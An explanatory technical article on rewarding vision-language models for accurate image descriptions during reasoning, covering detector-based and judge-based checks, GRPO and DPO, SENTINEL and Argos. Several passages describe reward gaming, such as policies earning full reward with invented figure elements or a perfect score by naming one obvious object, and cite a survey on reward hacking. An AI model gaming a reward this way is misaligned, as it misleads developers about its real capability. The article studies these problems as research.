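# Object detectors and image-text matching as rewards for multimodal reasoning, and the limits of detector-based ground truth

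## Why a reasoning model's account of an image needs an outside check

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many developers now train these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the attempts that end in the right answer more likely. This tends to raise scores on visual mathematics and similar tests, but it does not ensure that the model's statements about the image in its reasoning are true. Some researchers therefore check those statements with separate vision models, such as object detectors, and include the result in the training reward.

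*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a geometry question given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with about seven billion parameters. The model's response refers to a "right triangle OAE" that is not in the figure, yet ends with the correct answer. A reward based only on the answer gives this response full marks, the same as a response that describes the figure correctly. After training with such a reward, the model still cited an element missing from the figure (this time "RG") and still reached the right answer.

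### How a VLM comes to describe things that are not there

In the standard design, a visual encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projection layer converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them alongside the question's tokens (words or parts of words) and writes its response one token at a time. For each new token, it spreads attention weights, which sum to one, over the image tokens, the question and the words it has already written.

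When a reasoning model describes an image, no step compares the finished sentence with the picture. The model may write that a cup is beside the keyboard because the image tokens favour that sentence, or because cups and keyboards often appear together in its training data, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

In this field, a hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Naming an absent object is called object hallucination, but wrong colours, counts and positions are hallucinations too. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides the steps of a long response into perception ("solution A has five particles") and inference ("so A has more"). Only the perception steps can be true or false of the image, so only they can be checked against it.

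### Whether longer reasoning drifts from the image

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, measured whether training for reasoning makes hallucination worse. They compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL base models they were built on, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five tests of visual perception. All the reasoning models did worse than their base models. The drop was larger for models trained to imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning than for models trained with reinforcement learning alone. The reasoning models also placed less attention on the image tokens and more on the instructions.

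The same group then varied the length of the reasoning by capping the number of tokens, prompting the model to continue with the word "Wait", or shifting the model's internal activations along a direction that separates its long responses from its short ones. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew, and the best length was shorter for perception questions than for mathematics. Removing the content of the reasoning altogether also lowered accuracy, so shorter reasoning is not always better.

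They proposed a score, RH-AUC, to summarise the trade-off. It is the area under the curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy, measured at several reasoning lengths, with both accuracies rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on the group's own 1,000-question test. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest perception accuracy (63.3%) but an RH-AUC of only 0.52, because the score measures how well a model maintains the balance as length changes and is a poor guide to accuracy at any one length.

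These findings call for caution because all the models come from one family and Liu and colleagues did no controlled retraining, as they acknowledge. They also count poor answers on perception tests as hallucinations, rather than inspecting the content of the reasoning chain.

One explanation for drift, given in *Look on Demand* (2026), is that the number of image tokens is fixed while the text keeps growing, so the image's share of attention shrinks. If every token got equal weight, 1,000 image tokens would hold 91% of the attention alongside 100 text tokens, but only 48% after another 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Real attention is far from equal, but longer text still tends to reduce the image's share. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30% of tokens with the least visual attention are hallucinated markedly more often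 than the rest. This is an association, and attention may not be the only cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) instead names "divergent thinking" as a key cause.

A newer experiment complicates the account based on attention. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, studied eight more recent models from three families. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, as the earlier work would suggest. Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted every image token partway through the response to test whether the models still needed them. For Qwen3-VL-8B on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, deletion at token 50 cut accuracy from 72.3% to 64.6%, while deletion at token 200 cut it only to 71.7%. Most other combinations of model and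 test behaved similarly, although deletion at token 200 still cut Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the logic test LogicVista from 51.6% to 46.0%.

Fading attention to the image often does little harm to the final answer. The model may already have put what it needs from the image into words and be working from those. Sammani and Deligiannis did not measure whether late statements about the image were true, so their result does not contradict Liu and colleagues. If anything, it makes early statements matter more, because a model that draws on its earlier text instead of the image is unlikely to correct an early false statement by looking again.

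### What the training update rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule or program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. Developers usually add a small reward for following the required format. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete response sampled from it is called a rollout.

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one question the policy produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout *i* receives a reward R_i. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

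A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move. The advantage applies to the whole response, including any sentence about a triangle that is not in the image.

In a made-up group of four rollouts, the answer-only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The visual reward adds 0.5 if every object named in the reasoning is in the image.

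| Rollout | Answer | Objects named | Answer-only reward | Advantage | With visual reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | all present | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| B | right | one absent | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| C | wrong | all present | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | wrong | one absent | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

The answer-only reward gives A and B the same advantage. Adding the visual reward gives A a larger advantage than B, but B's stays positive because, at these weights, a right answer still counts for more than an accurate description. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

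The main alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model, so an outside check is used only to decide which text in a pair is better. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) argues that rewards based only on the answer can reinforce right answers reached from language alone, and it builds on DPO's pairwise form to compare the model's behaviour with and without the image.

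### How often a right answer hides a wrong description

Rollouts like B are common enough to matter. Uppaal and colleagues found that between 8.4% and 22.0% of ThinkLite-VL-7B's perception steps were unfaithful to the image, depending on the test. The test with the lowest rate of unfaithful steps also had the lowest accuracy (35.0%), so accuracy is not a reliable guide to faithfulness. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an answer-and-format reward. It averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven tests of spatial reasoning, but more than a quarter of the visual claims in its reasoning were inaccurate. In one example, its reasoning includes the claim that no paths are visible in a photograph, but its correct answer implies that there is one. Both papers used another VLM to label the steps, so their faithfulness figures are estimates.

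Reasoning that describes an image accurately is more likely to reach the right answer, but it often fails to. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) examines reasoning by InternVL3.5-8B on RealWorldQA, a test built on real-world scenes. Chains with at least one contradicted visual claim led to the right answer 34.41% of the time, compared with 51.10% for chains whose claims the image fully supported. A reward based only on the answer would have credited about a third of the unfaithful chains and given nothing to about half of the faithful ones. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports a stronger link, with chains free of hallucination almost always leading to answers free of hallucination. But such answers can still be wrong because of faulty logic.

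In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, but replaced every training image with a blank one. In a separate run, they used random images from the same dataset instead. The model had to invent the missing information, and it was rewarded when this happened to lead to the right answer. Accuracy still improved on test problems with their proper diagrams. A model can evidently learn much of what an answer-only reward teaches without seeing the relevant image, at least in diagram-based mathematics, though results may differ for photographs.

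Xiao and colleagues found no significant change in perception after answer-only training for two models, each tested on 50 problems. This is weak evidence that the training has no effect, because only six problems in each comparison came out differently before and after training, and the difference would have reached the usual 5% threshold only if all six had changed in the same direction. Their analysis of the trained models' failures on two mathematics tests is more informative. They traced between 68% and 78% of the wrong answers they examined to perception errors.

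### What detectors and matching models return

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a free-text object name, such as "umbrella", and returns boxes around the regions that match the name, each with a confidence score. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are examples. Older detectors recognize only a fixed list of categories, so they are of little use for checking a VLM's output, which may include any object.

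Whether an umbrella counts as present depends on the confidence threshold the user sets, because every box scoring below it is discarded. If the best box for "umbrella" scores 0.31, the umbrella counts as present at a threshold of 0.25 and absent at 0.35. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, where the detector reports an object that is not in the image, but increases false negatives, where it misses an object that is. In a reward, a false negative takes credit away from a true sentence, while a false positive gives credit to an invented object.

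Position needs its own measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two squares of 10 by 10 pixels start in the same place and one shifts sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels, half of each square, and cover 150 together, so their IoU is only 0.33.

An image-text matching model such as CLIP gives one score for how well a whole text fits an image or part of an image. It can score a full sentence, which a detector built for object names handles poorly, but it returns no bounding box and does not show which word caused a low score. A long, mostly accurate sentence with one invented object may still score fairly well.

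### Three sources for a visual reward

Human-drawn boxes are the oldest source of ground truth. A person marks and names the objects in an image, and the reward measures how well the policy's boxes or object names agree with that person's. Kancheti and colleagues use a reward of this general kind, which compares boxes in the reasoning with reference boxes from the training data using a variant of IoU. However, some reference boxes in datasets are pseudo-labels, which a model produced and later users treat as if a person had checked them.

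Detector output needs no annotation in advance, so it can be used for any image and, in principle, any object. The reward program runs the detector on whatever object the policy names and scores the sentence by the result. But the detector's box is a prediction, so it can be wrong. When Uppaal and colleagues added Grounding DINO boxes to help a VLM assess reasoning steps, the boxes rarely helped, because both the detector and the step that picked out object names introduced errors. In one test image, a table of factory expenses, the items to be located included "direct labor" and "15,000", which are text entries rather than physical objects such as umbrellas.

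A general VLM can also serve as judge by checking each sentence against the image, including claims about colours, relations and text that a detector cannot handle. Kancheti and colleagues combine such a judge with their box reward. The judge can also be wrong. The best one that Uppaal and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.69 with human annotators on the faithfulness of steps, which they consider acceptable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models raise a reward without doing the task better, points out that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. For example, a judge biased towards reporting a cup beside every keyboard would be a poor check on a policy with the same bias.

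Ground truth ordinarily means a record made by looking at the thing itself, independently of the systems under test. Of the three, only human-drawn boxes qualify. People do miss objects and draw sloppy boxes, and a label list may leave out half of what is in a room, but these mistakes do not come from patterns a model has learned about what usually appears in pictures. A detector's box and a judge's verdict are measurements whose error rates depend on the object and the image. However, human-drawn boxes exist only for the images and categories that someone paid to have labelled, while a reasoning model can name anything.

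## How a sentence is turned into a detector query and a verdict

An open-vocabulary detector accepts object names, not sentences, so checking a passage of reasoning with one takes several steps, each of which loses some information. A program usually splits the text into sentences, extracts the object names, queries the detector with them, discards boxes below a confidence threshold, and uses the remaining boxes to assign each sentence a verdict.

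Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, one blue mug to the right of the keyboard, and no monitor. The table shows how two sentences about this photograph go through the steps, with invented scores.

| Step | "Two red mugs stand to the left of the keyboard." | "There is no monitor on the desk." |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | mug, keyboard | monitor, desk |
| Best box score | 0.58, 0.71 | no box, 0.66 |
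| Threshold of 0.35 | both present | monitor absent, desk present |
| Verdict | supported | hallucinated |

The program accepts a sentence that is wrong about number, colour and position and rejects a true one, although the detector made no mistake in either case.

### From sentences to object names

Splitting the output into sentences is the easiest step. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) present SENTINEL, a method that builds training data from detector checks. They let the VLM write until it reaches a full stop and treat the result as one sentence. This suits captions, but in mathematical reasoning the full stop may be a decimal point, and a sentence like "It is larger than the other one" names no object, so there is nothing to query.

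Peng and colleagues extract names with a scene-graph parser, a model that rewrites a sentence as triples of subject, predicate and object. Their example, "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table", becomes (cat, is, little), (cat, is, black), (cat, sit on, chair) and (chair, next to, table). If the predicate is "is" or "are", the program keeps only the subject, because the other term is an attribute. From every other triple it keeps both the subject and the object. It then drops anything that is not a noun and makes plurals singular. Finally, it uses WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, to remove nouns for things like feelings, shapes, quantities, acts and locations. In the example, this leaves cat, chair and table.

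The parser had found the cat's size and colour and both spatial relations, but the program discards them because it checks only whether objects exist. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes the same limit in a reward that compares sets of objects. It suggests scoring pairs such as (mug, red) or whole triples instead, if a program can extract them reliably. Relations also need a different checker. *RelCheck* (2026) uses Grounding DINO for objects and a separate model, RelTR, for relations, each with its own threshold.

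A language model can do the extraction instead. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) prompts Llama-3.1-8B to list the objects that a caption explicitly mentions, in the singular and without attributes. "Two cups" becomes "cup", so a single detected cup satisfies a claim about two.

The simplest extractor is a word list. *HII-DPO* (2026) finds object words with a synonym dictionary. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) searches captions for the 80 object categories of COCO, a widely used set of human-annotated photographs, and for synonyms such as "mug" for cup and "sofa" for couch. A reward computed from human-drawn boxes needs a list like this because the policy may write "mug" where the annotator wrote "cup". A detector accepts "mug" directly, although its score may differ from the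 one for "cup".

Every such list is a compromise. Hsu and colleagues left out "table", "seat" and "container" because these words often refer to something outside the category. They also left out most role words, such as "chef", so an invented chef goes undetected. They dropped "orange" because their labelling model kept mistaking the colour for the fruit, and they had to screen out compounds, since a search for "dog" also matches "hot dog". Larger vocabularies have gaps too. *CLOSE* (2026) uses fixed rules to select from WordNet the 21,451 of 55,191 single-word nouns whose most common sense is a concrete thing, so its list excludes two-word names such as "traffic light".

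The object names can come from sources other than the text being tested. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) asks the VLM which objects someone would need to detect to answer the user's question. *PROVE* (2026), which reconstructs the prompt behind an image, combines the nouns in its captions with an inventory of everything visible, because the detector cannot find an object missing from the query list. For the same reason, a reward program that queries only the objects the policy named can estimate object precision (the share of named objects that are present) but not object recall (the share of present objects that the policy named), so a policy can get a perfect score by naming only one obvious object.

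### Mentions that are not claims

The sentence about the missing monitor belongs to a class that Hsu and colleagues call non-assertive: it names an object without claiming that the object is in the image. They distinguish four kinds:

- negation ("no cars are visible")
- hedged ("possibly a remote control")
- purpose ("a bench for people to sit on")
- depictive ("a painting of a ship")

One study collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five VLMs. GPT-4o labelled each mention as a claim or not from the text alone, and COCO's human annotations served as the ground truth for whether the object was present. Two people re-labelled 250 of the mentions, and GPT-4o's claim labels matched theirs about 91% of the time.

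Non-assertive mentions are rare, but so are hallucinations in newer models. Non-assertive mentions make up 1.3% of object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, and between 4.2% and 5.0% for the four newer models. The share of claimed objects that are absent falls from 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to between 5.7% and 8.9% for the newer models.

Hsu and colleagues tested how non-assertive mentions affect CHAIR, a standard metric that looks up each object word of a caption in the human annotations and counts the unmatched ones as hallucinations. CHAIR counted about half of all non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. Of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR wrongly counts about 25 of them. About 63 are real hallucinations, and CHAIR catches about 43 of these. It misses the others because it also accepts objects that appear in people's reference captions.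 More than a third of the hallucinations it counts for this model are therefore false alarms, compared with only about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

Having a language model read the caption solves part of the problem. THRONE, which uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that the object is present, counts at most 14% of negations as hallucinations, compared with 30% to 68% for CHAIR. It does no better than CHAIR on hedges and does worse on depictions. The wording of the instruction probably matters. Sun and colleagues tell their extractor to skip objects described with phrases like "might be", which should remove many hedges, but their prompt does not mention negations, depictions or purposes. Peng and colleagues describe no rule for filtering out negations, hedges, depictions or purposes.

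A program that extracts every noun and queries a detector for it treats each mention as a claim that the object is present, as CHAIR does. It would therefore penalise a policy for correctly writing that no cars are visible, or for admitting doubt. Hsu and colleagues did not test detector-based rewards, and they studied only captions. Reasoning chains that include rejected possibilities probably contain more negated or hedged mentions, though how many more is unknown. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a hedge should count as a claim is partly a matter of convention, and a reward designer has to choose a convention.

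### The query and the threshold

Grounding DINO accepts several names in one query and has two thresholds. The box threshold discards boxes that match no word of the query well enough, and the text threshold determines which words become a box's label. When a query contains several names, one label can include more than one of them. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) reports labels such as "red cylinder blue box green cylinder" and repairs them by keeping the longest single name that matches, which it calls only a partial solution. A verifier cannot use the unrepaired label to determine which of the three objects the detector found.

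Querying one name at a time avoids this but requires more detector runs. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which checks the steps of a reasoning chain rather than captions, runs a separate query for each object that has passed an earlier poll on whether it exists. It keeps only the confidence of the best box. This gives one number per name, which is convenient for a reward, but discards the number of boxes and their positions.

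There is no standard threshold. The navigation system uses 0.28, tuned by hand, while *RelCheck* uses 0.35 for objects. Even careful tuning can't produce one value that suits every image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives three examples from Grounding DINO:

| Query | Score | In the image? |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.61 | yes |
| flag | 0.41 | yes |
| handbag | 0.60 | no (it is a shopping bag) |

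No single threshold keeps the flag and rejects the handbag. The scores depend on an object's size, its prominence and whether something partly hides it, as well as on whether it is there. *When Prompts Override Vision* therefore sets the thresholds low and passes each detection to a VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, which confirms or rejects it after seeing the cropped region and a description of the whole image. This can remove false positives, but the final verdict then has the weaknesses of a general VLM acting as judge.

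### What a "not found" result is worth

Even a fairly good detector produces unreliable "hallucinated" labels if most of the objects the policy names are present. In a hypothetical example, a policy names 1,000 objects, of which 900 are present and 100 are hallucinated. The detector misses 20% of the present objects, so it wrongly labels 180 of them "hallucinated". It correctly finds nothing for 90% of the absent objects, which adds 90 correct labels. Only 90 of the 270 "hallucinated" labels, or one third, are correct.

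A second detector with the same error rates helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Both detectors then miss 4% of the present objects (36) and both find nothing for 81% of the absent ones (81), so when both find nothing, the object is absent 69% of the time. However, the detectors disagree on 306 of the 1,000 mentions, and a program that requires agreement leaves these undecided, although 288 of them refer to real objects.

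The gain depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard for any detector.

| "Hallucinated" label given when | Present objects mislabelled | Absent objects caught | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| one detector finds nothing | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| two detectors with independent errors find nothing | 36 | 81 | 69% |
| the second detector also misses half of the present objects that the first missed | 90 | 81 | 47% |
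| two detectors with identical errors find nothing | 180 | 90 | 33% |

The chance of a missed detection also grows with the number of objects a sentence names. If a true sentence names three objects, one detector misses at least one of them 49% of the time. This falls to about 12% if two independent detectors must agree that an object is missing. A rule that rejects any sentence with an undetected object therefore wrongly rejects detailed sentences most often.

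The accuracy of a detector's hallucination labels depends as much on how often the policy hallucinates as on the detector. At a hallucination rate of 28%, about what Hsu and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5, the single detector's hallucination labels would be right 64% of the time. At 6%, close to the lowest rate among their newer models, they would be right only 22% of the time. The same detector's hallucination labels therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, including during a successful training run.

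"Found" is a much safer verdict than "not found" in this example. Only 10 of the 730 objects the single detector finds are absent from the image, again because most named objects are present. A reward that only adds credit for found objects would therefore make fewer outright mistakes than one that subtracts credit for missing ones, but it would still withhold credit for the 180 real objects the detector misses.

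### How SENTINEL turns agreement into training data

SENTINEL applies the agreement rule. Peng and colleagues first examined captions for 300 COCO images and found that hallucinated objects become more frequent later in a caption. When they removed hallucinations from the second sentence, the later sentences also contained fewer. They concluded that training should target the first hallucination, before it leads to others.

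In the SENTINEL paper, objects were first checked while the VLM was writing. The model sampled five candidates for each sentence, and a program kept one whose objects Grounding DINO could find. This reduced hallucination but slowed the model down, mostly because of the extra sampling rather than the detector. SENTINEL moves the checks into training, where detectors help build preference pairs. The trained model then writes at normal speed without the detectors.

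For each image, the policy samples several candidates for the next sentence. The program extracts the object names and runs Grounding DINO and YOLO-World on each one. It labels an object factual if both detectors find it, hallucinated if neither does, and uncertain if they disagree. Suppose the caption so far reads "A desk stands by a window", and both detectors find the desk and the wall.

| Candidate next sentence | New object | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World | Label | Use |
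|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop sits on the desk. | laptop | found | found | factual | preferred |
| A cup stands on the desk. | cup | not found | not found | hallucinated | rejected |
| A lamp stands on the desk. | lamp | found | not found | uncertain | object ignored |
| A curtain hangs on the wall. | curtain | found | found | factual | not used |

The curtain sentence is accurate, but it mentions nothing from the text so far. Peng and colleagues prefer sentences that mention an object already named, here the desk. In their comparison, this preference barely changed hallucination, though the score on a test of general ability was one point higher.

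The program stores the laptop and cup sentences as a pair, together with the image, the prompt and the preceding text. It then appends the laptop sentence to the caption and samples again, so the next pair has a longer context that has already passed the detector check. Peng and colleagues obtained 8,600 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 from about 4,000 images, without using the images' human labels. *HII-DPO* builds similar pairs, which share their opening and differ in one sentence.

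Training uses a version of DPO that Peng and colleagues call context-aware DPO. For an image v, a prompt q, a context c, a preferred sentence y_w and a rejected sentence y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | v,q,c) / π_ref(y_w | v,q,c) ) − log( π(y_l | v,q,c) / π_ref(y_l | v,q,c) ) ] )

averaged over all pairs. Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to a sentence, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start the policy and the copy are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the laptop sentence by 5 and lowers that of the cup sentence by 5, the bracket becomes 10. With β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31.

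The context is the same for both sentences, so its words would contribute equally to both halves of the bracket and cancel out. The formula is therefore ordinary DPO with the preceding text treated as part of the prompt, but the kind of pair is new. When Peng and colleagues trained on the same number of whole captions instead, more than twice as many responses contained a hallucination. GRPO applies one advantage to an entire response, whereas this update concerns a single sentence. It still can't isolate the false word, because the rejected sentence also contains true words such as "on the desk".

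Peng and colleagues also compared detectors by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on data from each and measuring hallucination on Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions. With a single detector, every object it missed counted as hallucinated.

| Detector used to build the training data | Responses with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 6.6% | 3.8% |
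| YOLO-World | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| none (before training) | 52.7% | 28.0% |

Each of the three detectors greatly reduces hallucination on its own, and requiring two to agree roughly halves the rate that remains. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 responses, so the gap between Grounding DINO and YOLO-World alone is about six responses, too few to rank them. The gap between YOLO-World alone and the pair is about 17 responses, which is more convincing, although each setting was trained only once. The full method reaches 4.3% elsewhere in the paper, so this comparison probably used less training data. Peng and colleagues attribute OmDet's weaker result to false positives, which let hallucinated sentences pass as good ones.

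A further experiment supports leaving disagreements undecided. Ignoring uncertain objects gave a rate of 4.3%, compared with 8.3% when they were treated as hallucinated and 10.3% when they were treated as factual. Treating them as hallucinated makes the program reject more true sentences. Treating them as factual lets more invented objects into the preferred sentences and, through them, into the context for every later pair. The effect on the context seems to matter, since deliberately extending it with hallucinated sentences raised the rate to 14.3%.

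All of these experiments evaluate the labels through the model trained on them, so they do not show how often both detectors are wrong at once. They also do not show that detectors are the best available source of labels. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) later reported lower hallucination rates with a general VLM as judge.

Leaving cases undecided has a drawback that may not show in overall scores. Detectors are likely to disagree on the difficult objects, so the policy gets little training signal where it may need it most. *CLOSE* uses the agreement rule to evaluate a model, with two judges in place of two detectors. Both judged 6,686 items present and 426 absent, and they gave opposite verdicts on 277. Those 277 are a small share of all items, but they are about two thirds as many as the 426 confirmed hallucinations.

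### Weighting three tools instead of counting votes

A vote treats a score just above the threshold like a near-certain one. Sun and colleagues keep the scores and combine three of them: YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP, a variant of CLIP that examines regions of the image in order to find several objects. They use logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores to give the log-odds that the object is there:

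logit(p) = −1.7251 + 2.6723 × YOLO-World + 1.6066 × Grounding DINO + 2.2660 × TagCLIP

The probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). If all three scores are zero, the logit is −1.7251 and p is about 0.15. With scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the logit is −1.7251 + 1.6034 + 0.6426 + 1.1330 = 1.654, and p is about 0.84. A low score from one tool can't force a low probability by itself. Grounding DINO has the least influence. If the other two scores are zero, even a perfect score from it leaves p at 0.47.

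To fit the weights, Sun and colleagues needed objects that people had marked as present or absent. They found no dataset with exactly these labels, so they adapted M-HalDetect, in which annotators marked segments of captions by the VLM InstructBLIP as accurate or inaccurate. Each object took the label of its segment. They point out that this is a rough substitute because a segment can be inaccurate even when the object is in the image. If a caption calls a blue car red, the car may be labeled absent, and a detector that finds it will appear to be wrong.

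The labels were also imbalanced, with 10,793 accurate objects and 2,313 inaccurate ones. Sun and colleagues discarded accurate objects at random until both classes had 2,313. This stops the model from predicting "present" every time, but it also builds a 50% base rate into p. Restoring the original proportions adds log(10,793 / 2,313), or 1.54, to the log-odds. On data like these, an object that all three tools score at zero would then have a 0.45 probability of being present, rather than 0.15. In the example where p was 0.84, it rises to 0.96.

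They tested the formula by five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the balanced data and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation.

| Scores used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 72.2% | 75.3% | 66.0% |
| Grounding DINO | 70.4% | 68.4% | 76.1% |
| TagCLIP | 68.6% | 74.0% | 57.2% |
| all three | 74.5% | 76.2% | 71.4% |

Here precision is the share of "present" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the tools find. The combination is the most accurate, but it beats YOLO-World alone by only 2.3 points and misses 29% of the objects labelled present. Its accuracy and recall imply that it correctly rejects about 78% of those labelled absent. At the original proportions, only about 37% of its "absent" verdicts would be right, close to the one third in the invented example.

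The small gain suggests the tools often fail on the same objects. If their errors were independent, even a simple majority vote would be about 79% accurate. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, because a wrong label makes all three tools look wrong at once.

Sun and colleagues used p to label the words of 2,000 captions, not as a reward. They then trained a small classifier on those labels to filter sentences as LLaVA-1.5 generates them. Their labelling rule can add errors after the detectors have run. It first marks any sentence that mentions an absent object as inaccurate, then marks the phrase around each present object as accurate, up to the nearest comma or full stop. In "A man stands at the stove, with a dog at his feet", where the dog is invented, the rule correctly marks the part about the man as accurate. If the sentence instead ended "with a dog beside a bowl" and the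 bowl were real, the rule would mark that whole phrase as accurate, including the invented dog.

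## Rewards for pointing at the right place during reasoning

A detector can show that a photograph contains a mug, but not which mug a sentence refers to. If there are three, "the mug is chipped" could refer to any of them. Some researchers therefore train the policy to give a location for each object it names, either a point (a pair of pixel coordinates) or a box, and include the location's accuracy in the reward. Linking a phrase to a place in the image is called visual grounding. It makes it harder for the policy to make up objects, because a policy that mentions a mug without using the image must also say where the mug is.

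### How Argos scores a point

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng et al., 2025) presents Argos, a reward program developed mainly at Microsoft Research. The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first learns to write labelled points by imitating examples. In one example, the question is whether any vehicle has a spare tyre on its exterior, and the reasoning places a "jeep or utility vehicle" at x = 408, y = 179. Training then continues with GRPO, and Argos scores each rollout.

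For a photograph, the spatial part of the score takes four steps:

1. A program extracts every point and its label from the text.
2. An open-vocabulary detector searches the image for the label and returns a box.
3. A segmenter, a model that marks the pixels belonging to an object, turns the box into a mask.
4. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the mask and 0 if it does not.

The spatial reward is the mean over all N points in the response:

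R_spatial = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

A response with four points, three of them inside their masks, scores 0.75. The mask makes the test stricter than a box would. A round plate fills only 79% of the square around it, and a chair fills much less of its box, so a point can lie inside the box but on the floor behind the chair.

Tan and colleagues use the detector's box, which they call a "pseudo ground-truth", instead of a human-drawn one. They do not name the detector or the segmenter, so readers cannot look up how often either one is wrong.

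Detectors may work poorly on charts, maps and other synthetic images. For these, Argos replaces the detector with a pointing model, which returns a point for each label. The segmenter builds a mask from each point, and the policy's point scores 1 if it lies inside the mask.

Argos also handles video, scoring a point in a single frame as it would a point in a photograph. For an event that spans several frames, it shows the frames to GLM-4.5V, a general VLM, which returns 1 if they support the policy's description and 0 if they do not. The video reward therefore combines detector output with a VLM's judgments.

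Argos also selected the examples that the policy imitated. Tan and colleagues printed the coordinates of relevant objects on each image and had another VLM write reasoning that referred to them. Only about 3.1% of the resulting texts were usable. They discarded samples whose best Argos score was below 0.7 and ended up with about 85,000 examples. Because the same kind of check chose the examples and rewarded the policy, a consistent error in the tools can influence training twice.

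### Choosing the tools and scoring the reasoning

Tan and colleagues call Argos "agentic" because a multimodal language model chooses the scoring tools for each response. Its instructions list six:

- two for visual grounding, one for natural images and one for synthetic ones
- three for the answer: exact match, numerical closeness and equivalent meaning
- one for the quality of the reasoning

By default, the model picks one grounding tool and one answer tool, and may add the reasoning tool, which allows only twelve combinations. The model's input includes the policy's response as well as the question, so it could in principle choose different tools for two rollouts of the same question. GRPO would then compare scores that were measured in different ways.

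The numerical tool accepts answers within 5% of the true value. For true values below 1, the tolerance is a flat 0.05, so it accepts 0.14 when the right answer is 0.10.

The reasoning tool uses a larger teacher model, which receives the question q, the image v and the policy's reasoning r. The reward is the probability that the teacher assigns to the policy's answer ŷ:

R_reasoning = P(ŷ | q, r, v)

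Reasoning that counts three mugs should score well if the final answer is "three" and badly if it is "four". The score mainly tests whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so a false count can still score well if the answer repeats it. However, the teacher also receives the image as input and may favour a different answer.

### The gated reward

In a gated reward, the extra terms count only if the final answer is right. Argos combines its scores as follows:

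R = R_acc, if R_acc < τ

R = (w_A · R_acc + w_G · R_spatial + w_R · R_reasoning) / (w_A + w_G + w_R), if R_acc ≥ τ

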